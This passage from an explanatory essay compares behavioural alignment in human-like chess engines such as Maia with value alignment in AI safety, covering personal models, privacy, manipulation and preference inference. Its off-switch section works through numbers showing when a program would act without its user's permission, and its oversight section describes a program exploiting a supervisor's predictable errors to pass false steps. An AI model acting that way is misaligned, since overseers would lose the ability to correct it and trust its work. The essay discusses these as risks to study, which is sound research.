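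The researchers measured this "tricking" by how much more the opposing Maia lost on its next move when it moved after the agent than when it moved after the agent's weak partner. The extra loss was 1.38 percentage points for the expector agent, 0.54 for the tree agent and 0.25 for the attuned agent. Leela had no such effect. The expector agent also helped its own partner, reducing the loss on the partner's next move by 0.61 points if the weak opponent had moved in between and by 1.88 points if Leela had.

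They then built a version of the expector agent that only set traps and another that only helped its partner. The trap-setter scored 62.5% and the helper 57.0%, compared with 66.5% for the full agent. The helper still beat Leela's team, so cooperation contributes to the result. But setting traps for the weak opponent worked better, probably because it requires predicting only one move ahead.

Tricking opponents also matters in hand and brain. The tree agent had the best score, even though its guidance made its partner's moves slightly worse than the ones Maia would have chosen alone. Part of its advantage came from opponents making larger mistakes after it steered its partner to a different piece. A high team score is therefore weak evidence that the partner finds the agent easy to follow.

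### Models of particular people

Personal models raise further concerns because they can reveal who someone is. In the 2022 study, researchers ran all 400 personal models on 100 games by an unknown player and picked the model that predicted the most moves. This method identified the right player 98% of the time, compared with 0.25% for random guessing. With only the player's blunders, it was right 99% of the time.

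A small difference in accuracy is enough to identify a player because it adds up over many moves. Suppose the 100 games contain 3,000 of the player's moves, and the right model predicts 55% of them and a wrong one 50%. The right model would predict about 1,650 moves correctly and the wrong one about 1,500, while luck would typically shift either total by only about 27. The 2025 system needed only about 20 games to pick the right player out of 1,100 with 89% accuracy.

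McIlroy-Young and colleagues warned that such techniques could expose people who want to remain anonymous, and removed usernames from their own data. They also noted that cheats could use personal models to get around detection systems. Because each person's mistakes are distinctive, the models would be useful to a coach but are also a risk to privacy.

In *Mimetic Models*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) extend the discussion beyond chess. They define a mimetic model as one trained on a specific person's data to simulate what that person would do in new situations. A chess player could practise against a model of a future opponent, take back moves to try others, or have a superhuman engine search the model for weaknesses. Players already study their opponents' past games, but a model would automate much of this work and might reveal patterns that a human would miss. If only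 one player had access to such a model, the contest could become unfair.

The authors called it an open empirical question whether this would beat ordinary preparation. It still seems open, but there is now some evidence that models of individuals can partly predict how two people will play each other. Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, modelled eight elite players using only their games against players outside the group, then had the models play one another. One method brought the results closer to those of the players' real games, and another did much the same for their choice of openings. For openings, matching each model to the right player fitted the real games better than any of the other 40,319 possible assignments. The match was only partial, and the experiment didn't test whether practising against the models helps a person.

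McIlroy-Young and his co-authors are more worried about rehearsals outside competition. A job applicant, or someone preparing for a first date, could try dozens of answers on a model of the other person and learn which ones make the best impression. Normally, you have to reveal something about yourself to find out what another person likes, and each attempt carries some risk. Practising on a model removes both constraints, which makes manipulation easier. He and his co-authors don't treat every rehearsal as harmful, though, because practice may also help a well-qualified applicant communicate better.

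Consent is a problem even if the model learned only from public information. People who published their games or messages did not necessarily agree to let strangers practise on a simulation of them, and the practice may work best when they don't know about it. The paper also discusses the risk of replacement, since a tutoring company could build a model of a popular tutor and then decide it no longer needs the tutor.

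Deception is the most obvious danger, since a scammer could use a model of someone you trust to keep up a long conversation. People could also deceive others with models of themselves. If a model answers your email in your style, but more politely than you would, the recipient may think you made an effort that you didn't. Labelling the message would prevent that deception, but labelling a model of somebody else would not mean that person had consented to it.

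## How this differs from alignment in AI safety, and the objections

In AI safety, "alignment" usually concerns the goals a system pursues. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, defines his field as developing methods to make AI systems act according to "the goals and values of their users and of society". Many researchers add that people should be able to correct a system or switch it off, because designers are unlikely to specify those goals perfectly. Value alignment includes both requirements.

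| | Behavioural alignment | Value alignment |
|---|---|---|
| What the system has to match | The choices people make | What people want |
| Human mistakes | Part of what the system should reproduce | An obstacle to working out what people want |
| Measure of success | Share of decisions predicted correctly | No single agreed measure |
| Typical failure | A wrong prediction | Effective pursuit of the wrong goal |

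The two kinds of failure call for different remedies. In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Hadfield-Menell contrasts a self-driving system that crashes with a recommendation system that promotes extremist content because it keeps people watching. Better computer vision would prevent some crashes. But the recommendation system is already achieving the goal its designers gave it, and a more capable one could do more harm. Hadfield-Menell reserves the term "alignment failure" for cases like the recommendation system.

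When Maia predicts the wrong move, that is a failure of the first kind, which more data or a better network may fix. Maia also has a mild problem of the second kind, because training it to match as many human moves as possible makes it play better than the people it is supposed to resemble.

### Why neither implies the other

Suppose a fraudster has a model that predicts exactly how a particular pensioner will respond to any message. The fraudster's program tries thousands of messages on the model, then sends the one that will make her transfer her savings. The model is in perfect behavioural alignment with her, but the program uses it to work against what she wants. In *Mimetic Models*, McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that models of individuals could make people "far more vulnerable to manipulation and exploitation". The chess agent that set traps for weak opponents was a harmless example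 of this kind of manipulation.

A system can also be designed to help people but be bad at predicting them. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), Hadfield-Menell discusses Clippy, the animated paperclip that Microsoft added to Word in the 1990s. Clippy offered help with writing letters and always went away when the user said no, but it offered unwanted help so often that it became a joke among computer scientists. Hadfield-Menell uses it as an example of a system that is too obedient, but it also shows that designers' good intentions achieve little if the system can't predict the user.

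### Inferring goals from flawed behaviour

The two kinds of alignment overlap in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer what people want from what they do. Hadfield-Menell describes it in the interview as a form of behaviour modelling that assumes the person is pursuing a goal. Because people make mistakes, the method also needs a model of their mistakes.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. A program with the wrong theory of human error might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

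Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that no amount of behavioural data is enough to reveal the right theory. They describe a person by a goal *R* and a "planner" *p*, which stands for everything that turns the goal into actions, including biases and oversights. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any goal, some planner connects the two, because a planner can produce that behaviour regardless of the goal. An observer therefore cannot rule out any goal from behaviour alone.

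For example, here are four explanations of a chess player who often loses pieces by accident. In any given position, all four predict the same move.

| Goal | How the player chooses moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Looks for good moves but overlooks some threats |
| To lose | Reasons like the first player, then picks the move that looks worst for losing |
| To play exactly these moves | Always does what they want, without error |
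| None | Plays these moves whatever the goal |

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. The second is about as complex as the first, and the last two are simpler because they don't need a separate account of human psychology. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers have to add "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which they cannot get from observation alone.

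Their proof assumes that the observer can already predict everything the person will do, so greater accuracy alone can't turn behavioural alignment into value alignment. Even if Maia predicted every move by every player, we couldn't tell from its predictions alone what the players wanted.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar limit for people choosing between pairs of options. Their choices depend on what they value, what they notice and what they pick by default, and no amount of data on the choices alone can separate these influences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly concludes that in learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, the comparisons people make only partly determine what the system should be rewarded for.

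Learning what people want is still possible despite this result. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) points out that reliable statements of preference, or experiments that change a person's situation, can distinguish between explanations that fit the same records. In the chess example, you could ask the player whether they were trying to win.

Assumptions can also help in inferring preferences from behaviour. Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn people's biases if it was first shown how they acted in tasks with known goals. They used simulated people moving around a grid, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by a nearby reward. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that learned them planned inexactly, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit. For people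 who are still improving, as most chess students are, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) found that behaviour may reveal only their preferred action in each situation. Recovering the rest of their preferences took stronger assumptions about how they make mistakes.

### Why chess avoids the problem

In chess, the rules define winning, and it is usually safe to assume that both players want to win. An engine can score every move. If a player gives away a queen for nothing, an observer can call it a mistake without working out what the player values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that knowing someone's goal makes it easier to infer their beliefs, and gives the example of a server who wants to win the game.

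Chess records therefore seem well suited to the approach Shah and colleagues tried, although they did not use chess. But what a program learned about errors in chess, such as overlooking a fork, might not apply to errors elsewhere, such as overlooking a clause in a contract. The method assumes that people reason the same way across similar tasks, and Shah and colleagues caution that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

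Even in chess, a player's goal is not always clear. Someone may play a dubious gambit for fun, and an engine would count that as an error. Maia predicts the gambit without inferring whether the player wanted to win or to have fun.

### Human error and the off switch

A system's model of human error also affects whether it has reason to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues studied this in *The Off-Switch Game*, which he explains in the 2018 interview. A program that is unsure what its user wants always has reason to let the user switch it off if it believes the user is perfectly rational, but not necessarily if it believes the user is even slightly irrational.

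Suppose a program can take an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to its user (the numbers are invented). Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. If the program asks first and the user always decides correctly, the average rises to 5, because the user allows the good action and blocks the bad one. If the user decides wrongly 40% of the time, asking is worth only 1.8, so the program would do better to act without permission.

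Confidence has the same effect. If the program is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.2, while asking a user who is wrong only 10% of the time is worth about 8.5. A program that learns about its user over time may therefore lose its reason to accept oversight, which is dangerous because the program may be wrong. Hadfield-Menell says that a program becomes overconfident and disobeys too often if its model leaves out things people care about. He therefore thinks systems should stay open to correction even when this makes them less useful in theory.

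This complicates the case for modelling mistakes. An accurate estimate of how often chess players rated 1100 make mistakes would help a tutor decide when to step in, but a more powerful system could use the same kind of estimate as a reason to overrule people.

### Following and checking a stronger system

Researchers in both kinds of alignment also study how people can work with a system that is better than they are. McIlroy-Young and his co-authors want people to be able to learn from such a system and follow its decisions. AI safety researchers also want people to be able to check the system's work and reject that work when necessary, a problem they call scalable oversight.

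The interpretability test in the 2024 paper on skill-compatible AI measures whether a weaker partner can play on well after a machine's move. A supervisor also has to recognise bad moves, and a partner who follows up the machine's good moves well might still miss a terrible one. In chess, researchers can check the moves with another engine. But if a system is better than anything available to check it, the human's judgement matters much more.

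A program could use a model of its supervisor's mistakes to predict which steps in an argument the supervisor is likely to misjudge, and explain those more carefully. But it could also use the same predictions to find false steps that the supervisor would accept. Whether the model makes oversight easier depends on what the program is trying to achieve, which behavioural alignment leaves open.

### Is imitation really alignment?

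One could object that calling Maia's imitation of people "alignment" is misleading, because a system that copies people's choices may still fail to do what they want. This objection comes from the wider debate about AI safety, and nobody appears to have published it as a criticism of McIlroy-Young or the Maia papers.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues claimed less in 2020 than this objection implies. They called matching human behaviour a "second, distinct goal" and described reducing the gap between human and machine approaches as only a "basic step". The abstract for McIlroy-Young's 2021 talk also mentions only a first step towards aligning behaviour. Neither text presents the work as solving the problem of controlling AI.

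That answers the charge of overclaiming, but the word "alignment" can still confuse readers. The 2020 title specifies human behaviour, but the subtitle of *Maia-2* doesn't, so someone from AI safety could easily misread it. This group isn't alone in the usage, since Zhang and colleagues call a chess program "human-aligned" if it can match people's skill and behaviour. Rautureau, in *Human-Like Game-Playing Agents*, uses the clearer term "behavioural alignment".

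McIlroy-Young appears to have made no public statement about catastrophic risk from AI or the control of advanced systems. His use of "aligning" is not evidence of a view on either.

### Should a powerful system copy mistakes?

A medical program that reproduced doctors' errors would be a poor replacement for one that avoided them. Armstrong and Mindermann, who are not discussing Maia, note more generally that researchers often prefer learning a person's goal to imitating their actions when a system has to outperform people or work in new environments.

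This is a good objection to using an imitator to make important decisions, but a much weaker one to using it as a component of another system. The expector agent, for example, used Maia to predict its partner's mistakes but chose its own moves in order to win. A medical program could recommend the best treatment while using a model of doctors to predict which recommendations they would misread.

Monroe and colleagues argue that human compatibility and performance "need not be opposing goals". The network design behind Maia-3 also added more than 100 rating points to Leela, which later beat Stockfish in several tournaments. But the researchers trained separate networks, one on human games and the other on Leela's games against itself. They showed that one design can serve both goals, which is weaker than showing that one trained system can.

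### Do matching moves mean shared concepts?

A program might choose the same move as a person for different reasons. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts inside a network that plays at grandmaster level. The network had learned from a strong engine rather than from human moves, and they did not test Maia.

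The researchers took positions that experts had labelled for six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away). They trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from the network's internal activity at several of its 18 layers. In the early layers, the best method was right about 80% to 85% of the time for the clearest concepts. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%.

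They also collected 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces so that memorised openings are useless. Classifiers trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on these positions, falling from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its later layers move away from human ways of thinking.

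The second conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A simple classifier can fail to detect a concept that the network still has but stores in a more complicated form. The later layers also have to prepare a move, so they may keep only what that choice requires. The drop on Chess960 could partly come from the classifiers, which had themselves learned only from ordinary positions.

Monroe and colleagues used a tool called a transcoder to break Maia-3's internal activity into 8,192 features, and found many that respond to familiar tactics such as forks and pins, often on the squares involved. They call these results preliminary. They looked mainly at tactics, while Lomasov and colleagues looked at strategic concepts, so the two studies don't directly conflict. Neither establishes whether Maia predicts a mistake for the same reason a person makes it.

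The 2020 paper claims only to match observable behaviour, so the objection does not refute it. But the objection matters for teaching. A coach who knows that a student will probably take a poisoned pawn can set a suitable exercise. To explain the error, the coach also needs to know whether the student missed the reply or saw it and misjudged the resulting position.

The criticism of move-matching accuracy by Sogliuzzo and colleagues does apply directly to Maia, but it concerns the measure and not the word "alignment".

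### Will the results carry over from chess?

The objection that other fields may be different comes partly from the project's chosen scope, since McIlroy-Young and his co-authors left those fields to future work. It also follows from the general problem of inferring goals.

Incomplete records make prediction harder. A chess program has the same information about the board as the player, but a medical record may show that a doctor ordered an unusual test without showing that the patient looked pale. A model trained on the record could learn that the doctor sometimes orders unnecessary tests, when the doctor was responding sensibly to how the patient looked.

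The lack of a known objective causes a different problem. With good enough records, a model could learn to predict which candidates a recruiter will hire. But it would reproduce the recruiter's prejudices as faithfully as their good judgement. Its accuracy score would not distinguish the two, and hiring has no equivalent of Stockfish to evaluate the decisions.

The system itself may also change people's goals. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) criticise alignment research in general for treating preferences as fixed targets. They argue that people have several layers of preferences, from passing urges to lasting values, and that AI systems help shape these preferences. For example, a video service can turn a casual viewer into a devoted fan and then correctly predict what the fan will watch.

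In chess, the goal of winning stays the same while a student's behaviour changes. If a coach based on Maia works well, its model of the student should soon be out of date, and an engine can check whether the new moves are better. With a video service, accurate predictions don't show whether the viewer is better off.
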